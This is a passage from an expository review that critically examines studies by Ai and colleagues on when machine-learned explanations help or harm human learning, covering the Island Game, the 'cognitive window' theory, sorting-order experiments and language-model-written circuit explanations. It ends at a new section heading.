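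The use of a single game also limits the conclusions. Three-move wins had the longest rule, the most boards to study and the most moves to imagine, and they were the hardest positions to begin with. Any of these differences might explain a fall in performance, and the experiment varied them all together. Researchers could separate them by teaching a long rule and a short rule for the same positions, or by presenting the same rule in a shorter explanation. The study had only one rule at each level, and only one of those was long enough to test whether a rule's length causes the harm.

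The team had already tried the ordinary game on three groups, and its code page describes several versions of the experiment, with an interface that improved over time. Refining materials this way is sensible, and the researchers had a good reason to disguise the game. But the harmful result came from the version that finally showed clear effects, so the natural next step would be to repeat the experiment with the same materials and a new sample.

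### The researchers' caveats and later work

Ai and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they come from "a rather narrow domain". They note that their groups varied greatly in size, and they call for a wider range of problems and larger samples, which they suggest might resolve the conflict between the online workers' results and the students'. In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, Ai also calls the theoretical work preliminary and puts most of the emphasis on the benefits of explanations.

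No replication of the Island Game experiment appears to have been published. The same group's next study taught people to sort a list and to merge sorted lists, and compared different orders of teaching the two skills. Explanations had no significant effect on merging, which Ai and colleagues called a partial confirmation of their theory in the 2023 talk. The theory predicted no benefit for merging, rather than harm, because the merging rule gave learners no shortcut. The study did not reproduce the harmful result, but it was not a direct test of that result.

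## Rules too long to learn and rules that save no work

In the Island Game, explanations appeared to help people with two-move wins, hurt them with three-move wins and make no clear difference to one-move wins. Ai and colleagues account for all three results with a theory they call the cognitive window. It holds that an explanation can help only if its rule is short enough to learn and makes the task easier than working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. An explanation does harm if its rule is too long and has no benefit if the rule saves no work.

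### Michie's human window

The idea goes back to the "human window", which Michie (1982) discussed for game-playing programs in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. A computer can often solve a problem either by calculating or by remembering. To find square roots, for example, it could calculate each one on request, or square every likely number in advance and search the resulting list. Programs at the two extremes can be equally correct, but people have trouble with both.

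Michie (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, describes a chess program that relied entirely on memory. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had built a table of the best move for each of about four million positions in the ending of king and queen against king and rook. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, the International Masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day played the queen's side against it. They started from winning positions but could not win, even after many attempts. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending, but the program kept separating them. The masters wanted to know its strategy, but all anyone could tell them was that the moves were in the table.

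A program that relies on calculation has the opposite problem. It can list every line of play it considered, but the list may run to a million positions, too many for anyone to take in.

Van Emden and Vellino point out in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that people could carry out the instructions in Thompson's table as easily as they look up a telephone number, but could not understand them. People can understand the idea of looking ahead to the end of the game, but they can't do it because their short-term memory gives out after a few moves. The human window contains the programs that people can both understand and carry out. One way to fit a chess program into it is to divide the ending into stages, each with a goal that a player would recognise, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

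Michie was mainly concerned with people who supervise machines. When a Dutch steel company installed a highly automated rolling mill in 1975, output fell because the operators did not fully understand how the computer was controlling the mill and stepped in too late. The cognitive window is about people who do the task themselves after studying the machine's rule. Its two limits correspond roughly to Michie's two extremes, a table with four million entries, which is too long to learn, and a deep search, which takes too much work to carry out. Michie argued that people cannot follow programs outside the window. The newer theory adds that a rule can be so long that trying to learn it leaves people worse off than they would be with no explanation.

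### How long is too long

The limit on length comes from treating a learner as someone who is searching for a rule. Ai and colleagues assume that people consider possible rules, compare them with the examples and discard those that do not fit. The hypothesis space, S, is the set of all the rules a learner would have to consider. The theory predicts harm when S contains more rules than B, the largest number that the group can search:

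Eₑₓ < 0 if |S| > B, where B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

Here Eₑₓ is the explanatory effect and |S| is the number of rules in S. The other symbols are:

- n is the largest number of clauses in the rule that everyone in the group can understand.
- m is the number of templates for building a clause.
- j is the largest number of conditions that a clause can have.
- p is the number of predicates available to fill the templates.

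In plain English, one of MIPlain's four templates is "A has property P if A is linked by Q to some B that has property R." Filling in P, Q and R can give the rule "A position is winning if a move leads from it to a position where you have two pairs and your opponent has none."

The formula counts the ways to fill the templates. A clause with j conditions has 1 + j blanks, one for the property it defines and one for each condition. With m templates and p possible fillings for each blank, a single clause can take m × p^(1+j) forms. A set of n clauses involves n such choices, which gives (m × p^(1+j))^n.

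For the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2. The two predicates are making a move and counting a player's pairs. Each clause can therefore take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms.

| Number of clauses | Calculation | Possible rule sets | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32² | 1,024 | Estimated limit for online workers |
| 4 | 32⁴ | 1,048,576 | Estimated limit for students |
| 7 | 32⁷ | 34,359,738,368 | The three-move rule |

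Two of the seven clauses make up the two-move rule, which the three-move rule reuses. A learner who has already mastered the two-move rule needs only the other five. But the two-move rule then counts as a third predicate, so each clause can take 4 × 3³ = 108 forms, and the space shrinks only to 108⁵, or about 14.7 billion.

These figures are less informative than they look. Both use the same values of m, p and j, so 34 billion is larger than one million only because it is calculated for seven clauses instead of four. In this experiment, the theory amounts to a limit on the number of clauses.

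The size of the space also depends on what counts as a predicate. MIPlain's program defines several intermediate steps, which the count of two predicates excludes. Ai and colleagues' later study of sorting includes predicates that a program defines itself. By that method, the three-move program has nine predicates and its hypothesis space contains about 1.8 × 10²⁴ rule sets. Neither count covers the choice of whose pairs to look at or whether there should be none, one or two of them, though this is most of what a player has to remember.

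### From a long rule to worse play

Ai and colleagues argue that the harm comes from incomplete learning. People who learn only part of a long set of rules apply that part as if it were the whole, so their solutions are incomplete and errors are more likely.

The two-move rule is a simple example. Suppose in ordinary noughts and crosses, X holds both top corners, and O holds the middle squares of the top and bottom rows. X can win by taking the centre, which makes a pair on each diagonal and blocks O's column. A learner who remembers "make two pairs" but forgets "leave your opponent with none" might take a bottom corner instead. That also makes two pairs, but O then takes the centre and wins. Someone who didn't know the rule could find the right move just by noticing O's threat.

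The fragment does harm here because it replaces a better method, and the formula doesn't represent this replacement. A person who searches too large a space without success might end up with no rule, like many unaided learners, and the explanatory effect would then be about zero. To predict a negative effect, the theory has to assume that fragments of a long rule are worse guides than whatever people would have used otherwise. That may be true of only some rules, and the players' written answers contained no evidence of it for the three-move rule.

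### The mental work of applying a rule

The other half of the theory concerns the effort of using a rule after learning it. Ai and colleagues measure this effort by cognitive cost, which counts the symbols in every statement that a program evaluates on its way to an answer. They count as follows:

- An unknown costs 1.
- A name or number costs 1 for each letter or digit.
- A statement costs 1 for its predicate plus the cost of everything inside it.
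- The final "true" or "false" costs 1.

A noughts-and-crosses board costs 10, which is 1 for the predicate "board" and 1 for each of its nine squares. The researchers' main example is the cost of a single move. X holds the top-left, top-middle and centre squares, O holds the other three corners, and X moves to the middle of the bottom row.

| Statement | Symbols | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A move leads from this board to an unknown board | 1 for "move", 10 for the board, 1 for the unknown | 12 |
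| A move leads from this board to that board | 1 for "move", 10 for each board | 21 |
| True | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

This move happens to win the game, but the 34 symbols cover only finding a legal move. Checking that the move completes a line would take more symbols.

The theory then compares the cost of applying the learned rule with the cost of a basic solution, which is one that uses as few ready-made concepts as possible. For noughts and crosses, the only concepts needed are making a move and recognising a win. MIGO, the earlier program, used just these two, so its look-ahead rules serve as the basic solution. The prediction is

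Eₑₓ ≤ 0 if Cog(learned rule) ≥ Cog(basic solution),

where Cog is the cognitive cost, and the inequality has to hold for the problems that people face after studying.

The cost measure gives a rough idea of how much work a player avoids by counting pairs instead of looking ahead. Suppose X holds both top corners and a player wants to check that taking the centre wins. To look ahead, the player has to consider O's four possible replies and find a winning answer to each, which involves eight boards of 10 symbols each, or at least 80 symbols. The two-move rule needs only two statements about one board, that X has two pairs and that O has none. Each statement takes 13 symbols (10 for the board and 1 each for the predicate, the player and the number of pairs), for a total of 26.

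This is only a rough comparison, because it leaves out the work of finding the move, but it shows where the saving comes from. For three-move wins, looking ahead involves another move by each player, so there is more work to save. For one-move wins, MIGO and MIPlain have the same rule, so explaining it saves no work and the theory predicts no benefit.

### What the cost leaves out

Counting symbols lets researchers compare rules before anyone tries to learn them, but the count may be a poor measure of effort. Ai and colleagues ignore the work of applying a basic concept, such as counting pairs, to keep the calculation simple. A program can treat "X has two pairs" as a single statement, but a person has to inspect up to eight lines to check it. The formula also assigns the same effort to the Island Game, where the lines are hard to see, as to ordinary noughts and crosses.

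Cognitive cost also accumulates, whereas working memory limits how much a person can keep in mind at once. Someone following a long recipe may never have to remember more than the current step, but the cognitive cost rises with every step. Players could also see the board on the screen, so they did not have to remember its nine squares. An experienced player might recognise a whole arrangement as one chunk.

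In the sorting study, Ai and colleagues added a cap on the number of statements that count towards a program's cost, to represent the limits of working memory and ensure that the calculation ends. In their example, a program merges two lists of one number each, and its cost is 60 with a cap of four statements. But those four statements only put the numbers into two "bags", before the program compares them. Whether one method has a higher cost than another may therefore depend on where researchers set the cap.

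Even with a better measure, the prediction would be hard to refute, because it allows the explanatory effect to be zero or negative and only a benefit would count against it. The researchers did predict the sorting study's null result for merging in advance, but that study compared only 40 people who had explanations with 39 who did not. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a short explanation.

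### Does the Island Game confirm the theory?

The predictions for the three rules line up with the reported results.

| Rule | Clauses | Cost compared with looking ahead | Prediction | Result among online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 1 | The same | No benefit | No clear benefit |
| Win in two moves | 2 | Lower | A benefit is possible | Benefit |
| Win in three moves | 7 | Lower | Harm | Harm reported |

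The theory specifies only when explanations should fail, so it does not strictly predict the benefit for two-move wins. A rule that meets both requirements might still not help.

The match is also less impressive because the limit on length was estimated from the same experiment, so it can describe the results but did not predict them. Ai and colleagues planned to test whether harm followed when people studied a rule that they "cannot recall fully", but they did not set a maximum number of clauses beforehand. They estimated the maximum from people's written answers, noted that the three-move rule exceeded it, and counted the fall in scores as confirmation.

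The overlap may not extend to individual people, because the limit for the online workers may come from different people than those whose scores fell. The researchers describe the 30 workers who wrote answers as a different subsample from the 58 whose scores they analysed, and the two add up to fewer than the 90 who took part. All of the students wrote answers, so the same people supplied both the limit and the scores, but their scores showed no significant harm.

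The limit is questionable even as an estimate. It draws on answers from both the groups given explanations and the unaided groups, who never saw an explanation and so cannot show how much of one a learner retains. The researchers also counted the conditions about pairs that people mentioned, not the clauses they knew, so the counts had to be converted. Few workers mentioned more than one condition, and few students more than two. In the first four clauses of the three-move program, a clause about making a move alternates with a clause about counting pairs, so one condition corresponds to two clauses and two conditions to four.

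This conversion affects the prediction for two-move wins. The two-move rule has two clauses, one of which contains both of its conditions about pairs. If the workers' limit is two clauses, the rule just fits. If their limit is one condition, the rule is too long, and the theory predicts harm in the one case where explanations helped them.

An older limit would also have changed the prediction for three-move wins from harm to no harm. The early chess learner capped each definition at seven clauses, plus or minus two, and every definition in MIPlain's program falls within that cap. The three-move rule as a whole has seven clauses, so it would have passed even if the cap had applied to the whole rule.

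Only one rule exceeded the estimated limits, and it was for the hardest positions. The rules had one, two and seven clauses, so any limit from two to six clauses would fit the workers' results equally well.

Ai and colleagues are also inconsistent about when harm should occur. Their introduction links harm to rules that are both complex and hard to apply, but in their formal statement excessive length is enough. The three-move rule was long, but by their own reckoning it took less work to apply than looking ahead. It therefore counts as harmful under the formal statement but not under the introduction's version.

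### Do people search for rules?

A more basic objection is that an explanation should spare people the search. People who work from examples alone have to find a rule among many possibilities, but those who read the rule only have to understand and remember it. Someone reading a telephone number off a card, for example, does not search through the billions of other possible numbers.

Part of the answer is that people in the Island Game never read a general statement of the three-move rule. They had to work it out from explanations of particular boards, so they may still have had to do some searching. But the explanations surely narrowed the possibilities, and the formula doesn't account for this.

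The order of the search matters too. The psychological research behind the theory suggests that people consider possible rules in some order of preference. If so, a learner could quickly find a rule that came to mind early, even in an enormous space, and could miss one that seemed unnatural in a small space. A good explanation might work by leading people to consider the right rule sooner, in which case the size of the space would be a poor guide to whether they will learn it.

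A simpler version of the theory could leave out the search and assume that people forget parts of long instructions and sometimes misuse the parts they remember. This version is easier to believe than the full model and would account for the same results. But it has no formula for predicting when instructions become too long, so researchers would have to find the limit by experiment for each kind of learner and task.

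### What can be said for the theory

The theory is not true by definition, because people's written answers and their choice of moves are separate measures. People can benefit from a rule they cannot fully recall, as the workers did with two-move wins, even though very few of them could state that rule in full. The three-move explanation might have helped in the same way, so its apparent failure was a real finding.

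Any limit from two to six clauses gives the same predictions for the three rules, so a moderate error in estimating it would not have changed the outcome.

The cognitive window offers a reason why explanations helped with two-move wins, the middle level of difficulty, where there is work to save and the rule is still manageable. Explanations should have helped most with three-move wins if they simply became more useful as tasks got harder, and they should not have helped with two-move wins if they were only a distraction. Another theory might account for this pattern equally well, but it would have to explain the benefit as well as the harm.

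The limit can reasonably vary between groups, since a rule that overwhelms one group may be easy for another. This is a problem only if researchers estimate a new limit after each experiment, because they could then explain almost any result by saying the rule was too long for the people who did badly.

### An independent test

A fair test would first measure the limit separately. Researchers could teach one group rules of different lengths on an unrelated task, find the length at which people can no longer use them, and publish it. They would then teach new people from the same population Island Game rules with, say, three to seven clauses. The positions for each rule should be equally hard for unaided learners, so that harder positions could not explain any harm from the longer rules. It would count against the theory if harm appeared well below the published limit, or if a study large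 enough to detect harm found none well above it.

Length and effort also need separate tests. MIGO and MIPlain provide two correct rules for two-move wins, one that requires looking ahead and one that requires counting pairs. MIGO's rule has three clauses if it includes the rule for winning in one move, and MIPlain's has two, so both are within the limit of four estimated for students. Researchers could teach each rule to a different group of students and compare both groups with unaided learners. According to the theory, only the group that learned to count pairs should do better than the unaided group. To support the prediction that MIGO's rule brings no benefit, the researchers would have to decide beforehand what size of benefit is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

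An experiment could also directly test whether fragments cause the harm. One group would study the full three-move explanation, and another would learn only the fragment "make one pair". If fragments cause the harm, the fragment alone should hurt people's play about as much as the full explanation does. Both groups' mistakes should also be concentrated on moves that make one pair but do not lead to a win.

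## Teaching a complex rule in smaller steps

If long rules do harm because people can't take them in all at once, it should help to teach the parts first. Someone who can already make pastry needs only one line about it in a recipe for a pie. Ai and colleagues tested the idea by teaching people to sort fruit by weight.

### How a known concept shortens the next rule

The reasoning comes from work on learning programs. Cropper (2019), in *Playgol*, worked out when a program benefits from saving its earlier solutions as new predicates. Every saved predicate adds ways to fill each clause, which enlarges the hypothesis space. But if the next rule can use a saved predicate, it may need fewer clauses, which shrinks the space much more. Saving is worthwhile when

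n × ln(p) > (n − k) × ln(p + c)

Here n is the number of clauses the rule would need without the added predicates, p is the number of initial predicates, k is the number of clauses saved, and c is the number of predicates added. Adding a concept that saves no clauses only makes the search harder.

Cropper tried this with a simulated robot that had to move itself and a ball around a five-by-five grid. The program first generated random practice tasks and saved any solutions it found. It solved 12% of the test tasks without practice and almost all of them after 1,000 practice tasks.

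Ai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people, which they call an analogy. Learning to merge lists first shortens their program's sorting rule from five clauses to three, but increases the number of predicates it uses from six to eight. The condition holds because 5 × ln(6), about 9.0, is greater than 3 × ln(8), about 6.2. With the program's two templates, the number of possible rule sets falls from about 15 trillion to about 1.1 billion.

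With two rules, the learner has six clauses to remember instead of five, because merging has three clauses of its own. The advantage is that the learner never has to find more than three at once.

### Merging before sorting

Merge sort builds a sorted list by combining shorter sorted lists. Suppose the list is 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1.

1. Put each neighbouring pair in order, which gives 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3.
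2. Merge the first two pairs by repeatedly comparing the smallest number left in each and taking the smaller. The comparisons are 4 with 2, 4 with 5, and 6 with 5. The 6 is then the only number left, so it goes at the end, which gives 2–4–5–6.
3. Merge this with 1–3 in the same way, which gives 1–2–3–4–5–6.

Six numbers form 15 possible pairs, but the whole process takes only nine comparisons because the numbers in each shorter list are already in order.

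In the experiment, pictures of fruit replaced the numbers, and participants could find out which of two fruits was heavier only by using an on-screen balance scale. A robot called Alice taught merging, and another called Bob taught sorting. Participants read at the start that the two tasks were connected.

Half the participants practised merging before sorting, and the rest practised sorting first. Within each half, one group saw explanations of merging and the other saw only which answers were right and wrong. The explanations showed each comparison in words and pictures, for example that fruit C went before fruit B because C was lighter. Nobody saw an explanation of sorting, because that would have introduced merging too early to the people who sorted first.

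The merging task had six practice problems and five test problems, and the sorting task had four and eight. During sorting practice, participants saw how many comparisons Bob had needed and tried to use fewer. The researchers chose some lists on which merge sort needs fewer comparisons than insertion sort, a common method of adding one item at a time to a sorted row.

The researchers scored each answer by how closely its order correlated with the correct one. A perfect order scored 1, and the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scored 0.657. If the correlation was negative, they dropped the minus sign and halved the score, because the person might have sorted correctly but in the wrong direction.

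### Order had an effect, but explanations had none that was significant

The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a test of abstract reasoning were within one standard deviation of the average. This left three groups of 20 and one of 19.

People who learned merging first did better on the sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and their effect did not differ significantly between the two teaching orders.

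The average sorting scores below combine the figures that Ai and colleagues give for different strategies.

| Group | Average sorting score |
|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | 0.75 |
| Merging first, without explanations | 0.83 |
| Sorting first, with explanations | 0.71 |
| Sorting first, without explanations | 0.70 |

The best-scoring group had no explanations. Among people who learned merging first, those with explanations scored 0.08 lower on average, but this does not establish harm because neither the overall effect of explanations nor the interaction was significant. The study was also too small to establish that explanations were harmless. With about 20 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the effect of explanations differed between the two orders by about 1.25 standard deviations, a very large difference.

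Forgetting is another possible cause of the order effect. Everyone took the sorting test last. People who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had practised merging and been tested on it in between, and may have forgotten some of what they learned about sorting. Ai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that people also changed their strategies, which differences in recall would not explain. A group that did an unrelated task between sorting practice and the test would have helped to show whether forgetting caused the effect.

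The p-value for order may also be too low. The analysis seems to have treated all 632 test answers as independent, since the published averages and spreads reproduce the F value almost exactly under that assumption. But the answers came from only 79 people, and someone who sorts one list badly will probably sort the next one badly too. If the correlation between one person's answers were as low as 0.25, accounting for it would raise the p-value to just above 0.05.

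### Matching people's comparisons to sorting algorithms

The researchers also recorded which fruits people weighed against each other, and in what order. They compared each record with 24 versions of known sorting algorithms run on the same list. To match, the person and the algorithm had to make many of the same comparisons in a similar order. In one example, a person made the same nine comparisons as merge sort but put all three pairs in order before merging any of them. The two sequences of comparisons had a correlation of 0.9, so the person's method counted as merge sort.

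This method can detect a sensible strategy even when the final answer is wrong, but the test for shared comparisons is slightly too lenient. In the example, it counts 21 possible pairs instead of 15 because it includes each fruit paired with itself. Nobody would weigh a fruit against itself, so the six extra pairs always count as agreement. Someone who made nine comparisons, eight of them the same as the algorithm's, would pass this part of the test only because of those six pairs. Each record also had 24 chances to match something, and Ai and colleagues do not report how often random comparisons would match.

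In each group, a different strategy gained the most between practice and the test.

| Group | Strategy | Share of answers, practice to test | People who used it at least once, practice to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | Quick sort | 17.5% to 23.8% | 7 to 13 of 20 |
| Merging first, without explanations | Merge sort | 2.5% to 10.0% | 2 to 9 of 20 |
| Sorting first, with explanations | Dictionary sort | 5.0% to 13.8% | 4 to 10 of 20 |
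| Sorting first, without explanations | Insertion sort | 18.4% to 24.3% | 7 to 18 of 19 |

Quick sort picks one item, divides the rest into lighter and heavier, and repeats this within each part. Dictionary sort finds the place for a new item by comparing it with the middle item of the sorted row, then with the middle item of the half where it belongs, and so on. The increase in users was significant for every strategy except dictionary sort.

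### Did explanations lead to better strategies?

Ai and colleagues conclude that learning merging first, with explanations, led people to adopt an efficient strategy that improved their performance. In that group, answers that matched quick sort averaged 0.834, and the rest averaged 0.729 (p = 0.043). The researchers suggest that explanations taught people to avoid redundant comparisons, which they could also do in quick sort.

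The evidence for this is weak. The number of people who used a strategy at least once would probably have risen anyway, because the test had eight problems and practice had only four. Someone with a 17.5% chance of choosing quick sort on each problem would have a 54% chance of using it at least once in four problems and a 79% chance in eight. The share of answers that matched quick sort rose by about six percentage points, but the share that matched no algorithm fell from 42.5% to 25%, so some people may have been using a rough version of quick sort from the start and become more consistent.

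Consistency could also explain the higher scores, because the other answers included some that matched no algorithm, and some of those presumably came from people with no method. In the group that sorted first without explanations, insertion sort had a bigger advantage, averaging 0.877 against 0.644 for the other answers. That group had neither of the supposed benefits, yet its members also moved significantly towards a strategy that scored better than the alternatives. The p-value of 0.043 is also fragile. The published figures suggest it came from a one-sided test that treated the group's 160 answers as independent. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

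People who learned merging first without explanations moved most clearly towards merge sort, the strategy the lessons were building up to. Merge sort's share of their answers quadrupled, which is more than the extra test problems would easily explain. Among people who learned merging first with explanations, only 2.5% of test answers matched merge sort. The explanations therefore don't seem to have helped people build on merging, though they might have helped in some less direct way.

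People can also find sorting strategies without any lesson. Yang, Thompson and Kidd, in *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, asked 123 children aged four to nine to order six cartoon bunnies by height while a wall hid the bunnies. The children learned after each attempt how accurate and efficient they had been, but nobody taught them a method. Of the 123, 67 compared the bunnies in sequences characteristic of at least one of two standard sorting algorithms. The researchers calculated that chance would produce one algorithm's pattern in 0.003% of attempts and the other's in 0.13%.

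Ai and colleagues nevertheless state in the sorting study's abstract that explanations of one task can improve people's comprehension of a later one. They tested this by comparing sorting scores, and they list the hypothesis as not confirmed. A change of strategy might be useful if it saved effort or prepared people for longer lists, but the sorting test did not show that it made people with explanations better at the task.

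### Other experiments on order

*A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2023) gives more persuasive evidence that order matters. Participants watched "magic eggs" change the length of a stick and tried to work out the rule, which was to multiply the length by the number of stripes on the egg and then subtract the number of spots. One group saw three examples in which only the stripes mattered, then three that also involved spots. Another group saw the same two sets in reverse order.

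By the end, everyone had seen the same evidence, and all of it was still on the screen. But 38% of people who started with the simpler examples could state the rule, compared with 6% of those who started with the harder ones. Predictions for new eggs matched the rule 44.7% of the time in the first group and 22.6% in the second. Nearly 90% of the people who started with the harder examples wrote down a complicated first guess, and half of those kept it or made it more complicated after seeing the simpler examples. A poor order may therefore hurt learning by committing people to a bad idea early, as well as by giving them too much to search through.

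But the order of the steps does not always matter. In *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task*, Mi and Summerfield (2026) had people predict sun or rain from shapes that each gave some evidence for one or the other. People who practised mainly with one shape at a time later judged sets of three more accurately than people who had always practised with three. In another experiment, some people went from one shape to three and others from three to one. Both groups did better than people who always saw three, with no noticeable difference between them.

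The difference may come from whether learning one part depends on knowing another. The evidence from the shapes adds up, so people can learn about each shape without understanding the others. The effect of the spots is much easier to work out once people know what the stripes do. Sorting is like the egg task in this respect, because merging is a step in merge sort. But everyone in the sorting study had a separate lesson on merging, so the study compared only the order of the lessons and cannot show whether splitting up the material helped.

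### Whether smaller steps prevent harm

The sorting study found no harm from explanations, but it was not set up to show that a better teaching order can prevent harm, because it included no harmful explanation to test. According to the cognitive window theory, the danger comes from long explanations, and participants were given explanations only of merging, the simpler skill.

The merging result raises a question about the theory's limit on length. The Island Game results suggested that online workers could manage only two clauses, but the merging rule has three. If the same limit applied to the online workers in the sorting study, explanations of merging should have done harm. Perhaps these workers could manage more than two, or the harm was too small for the study to detect.

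Researchers could use the Island Game to test directly whether overload causes the harm. Some people would practise two-move wins until they mastered them, then study three-move wins, while others would start with three-move wins. Both groups would be split, with some people getting the explanation of three-move wins and the rest seeing only the examples and answers. If overload causes the harm, the explanation should lower scores less, or not at all, among people who mastered two-move wins first.

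## Explanations written by language models, and which learners they suit

The explanations in the Island Game and sorting experiments came from templates that the researchers wrote by hand for each task. Ai, Langer and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could write them instead. In a study first posted in September 2025 and since revised, they taught people to find faults in electrical circuits. One group read explanations by language models, another read short ones by human experts, and a third learned unaided.

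The groups did not differ significantly on the final test. People who started well seemed to learn more from the experts' text than from the models' text or from no explanation, but this finding comes from an unplanned analysis.

### Choosing the most informative test

Each circuit connects a battery to a light bulb through several gates, which are components that pass power along. The bulb is dark because one gate is faulty. A person can narrow down which one by supplying power at a point partway through the circuit. The fault is before that point if the bulb lights up, and after it if the bulb stays dark.

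Suppose eight gates stand in a row and each is equally likely to be faulty. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and eight equally likely suspects amount to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A test after gate 4 always leaves four suspects, or 2 bits, so it gains 1 bit of information. A test after gate 2 leaves two suspects a quarter of the time and six the rest of the time. The average uncertainty left is

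¼ × log₂ 2 + ¾ × log₂ 6 ≈ 2.19 bits,

so the test gains only about 0.81 bits.

| Where to test | Suspects left if the bulb lights | Suspects left if it stays dark | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| After gate 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.54 bits |
| After gate 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.81 bits |
| After gate 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.95 bits |
| After gate 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 bit |

The study scored each choice by dividing the information it gained by the most that any available test could gain, so the best test always scored 1. With five gates in a row, for example, the best test splits them into two and three and gains 0.97 bits. A test that splits them into one and four gains 0.72 bits, so it would score 0.72 / 0.97, or about 0.74.

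Circuits with branches are harder because power may reach the bulb by a route that bypasses the test point. A person must then work out which gates can send power to the bulb only through that point. Those gates form one group and the rest form another, and the best test makes the two groups as close in size as possible.

### How the models wrote and graded the explanations

Hopper, an inductive logic programming system, learned this strategy in five steps. It learned to recognise gates whose power can flow only through a given point, then to divide the gates into two groups, count each group, find the most even division and pick the matching test. The later steps reused concepts from the earlier ones.

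Hopper's rules are computer code. Two small coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder2 15B, interpreted the code, and a reasoning model used their answers to write an explanation in ordinary English. Language models then graded the explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues collected 3,024 grades for the circuit explanations, checked the top quarter by hand and chose one explanation for each of three lessons. DeepSeek R1 wrote the first two and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the third. Newer models have superseded all of these, so the trial is a poor guide to how well current models explain.

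The graders rated the pipeline's explanations above the handmade templates from the Island Game and sorting studies, which they rated less accessible and less educational. Yet the Island Game templates seemed to help people with two-move wins. The grades were also an unreliable measure of correctness. One explanation relied on counting the gates before and after each test point, which does not work in circuits with branches, but it received an 8 from DeepSeek R1, which had generated it, a 6 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a 9 from OpenAI's o3-mini.

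Checking by hand did not remove every mistake. Ai, Langer and colleagues describe the text they chose for the second lesson as a correct account of the learned strategy, but it reverses a key relation. Hopper's rule selects gates before the test point that send power only through it, while the model's text selects gates after the test point that receive power only from it. Both descriptions divide a single row of gates the same way, but in a circuit with branches, the model's version can put a gate in the wrong group.

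The text also says that gates outside its chosen group may be faulty whatever the test result. In the row of eight, if the bulb stays dark in a test after gate 4, that shows that gates 1 to 4 are not faulty, but a reader who followed the text would still suspect them.

### What learners gained

Ai, Langer and colleagues recruited 150 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed data from 144 of them: 40 learned unaided, 62 read the models' explanations and 42 read the experts'. Everyone took the three lessons and then answered 15 test questions, five each on circuits, water pipes and ordered lists.

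The researchers preregistered their main analysis, meaning they recorded it publicly before running it. The analysis tested whether the three groups' scores differed in any direction.

| Test problems | p-value for any difference between the groups |
|---|---|
| Electrical circuits | 0.32 |
| Water pipes | 0.85 |
| Ordered lists | 0.41 |

The fault-finding study found that the explanations failed to help, but it found no significant loss on any kind of problem. In the Island Game, by contrast, Ai and colleagues reported a significant fall in scores on three-move wins. The fault-finding study could have missed a moderate loss or benefit, because with 40 people in one group and 62 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations.

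Ai, Langer and colleagues suspect that the models wrote too much, which would fit the cognitive window theory. For the third lesson, the graders' reference answer, written by a human, explains in 38 words that the best test is the one whose smaller group is largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation runs to more than 300 words and introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator".

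However, the models' text was longer, differed in style and was partly wrong, so the trial can't isolate the effect of length. Researchers could find out which of these differences mattered by asking experts and models each to write a short version and a long version, then correcting all four before anyone studies them. If length is the problem, learners should do worse with both long versions. Learners in the trial also couldn't ask for clarification, as people using a chat assistant can.

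### The people who started well

After the main analysis, the researchers divided participants by their initial performance into 56 strong starters and 88 weak starters. On circuit problems, the effect of the explanations differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.021).

Strong starters who read the experts' text scored 1.08 standard deviations higher than those who learned unaided (p = 0.046, corrected for multiple comparisons). If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the experts' text scored higher than about 86% of the unaided learners. Strong starters who read the experts' text also scored 0.97 standard deviations higher than those who read the models' text (p = 0.038). The models' text gave strong starters no significant advantage over unaided learning (p = 0.75).

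This result suggests that the learned strategy was worth teaching but that the models' text taught it badly. But the result is exploratory, because the researchers found it by searching the data after the planned tests found nothing. It is a reason to run another experiment, and relying on it before then would be risky.

With about 19 strong starters per condition, a difference must be around 0.66 standard deviations to reach significance even before correction, so significant differences tend to be exaggerated. The difference between strong and weak starters is also borderline, because its p-value of 0.021 is just above the threshold of 0.017 after correction for three kinds of problem.

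The experts' text seemed to help on the other two kinds of problem only after the researchers split the sample again by reading time. On ordered lists, it seemed to help strong starters who read slowly. On water pipes, it seemed to help strong starters who read quickly, but only on the harder questions (p = 0.052 against unaided learning). There is no obvious reason why slow reading should matter for lists and quick reading for pipes, and a search through enough small groups will usually turn up some differences by chance.

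Another concern is how the researchers identified strong starters. They used people's performance on the "first trial", and elsewhere in the paper the trials are the test questions that came after the lessons. If the term means the same thing here, people had already read the explanations when the researchers measured how well they started. Some might then have been strong starters because an explanation helped them, so comparing them with unaided strong starters would not be a fair test. The researchers found no significant difference in how the conditions were spread across strong and weak starters (p = 0.38), which is reassuring but does not rule out the problem. A test before the first lesson would have avoided it.

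This finding's prominence changed between versions of the paper. The first version's abstract reported no significant improvement in people's performance and suggested that long explanations may overwhelm people on simpler problems. The revised abstract presents the result for strong starters first and does not mention that the experts' text also made no significant difference across the whole sample.

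### When guidance gets in the way of experience

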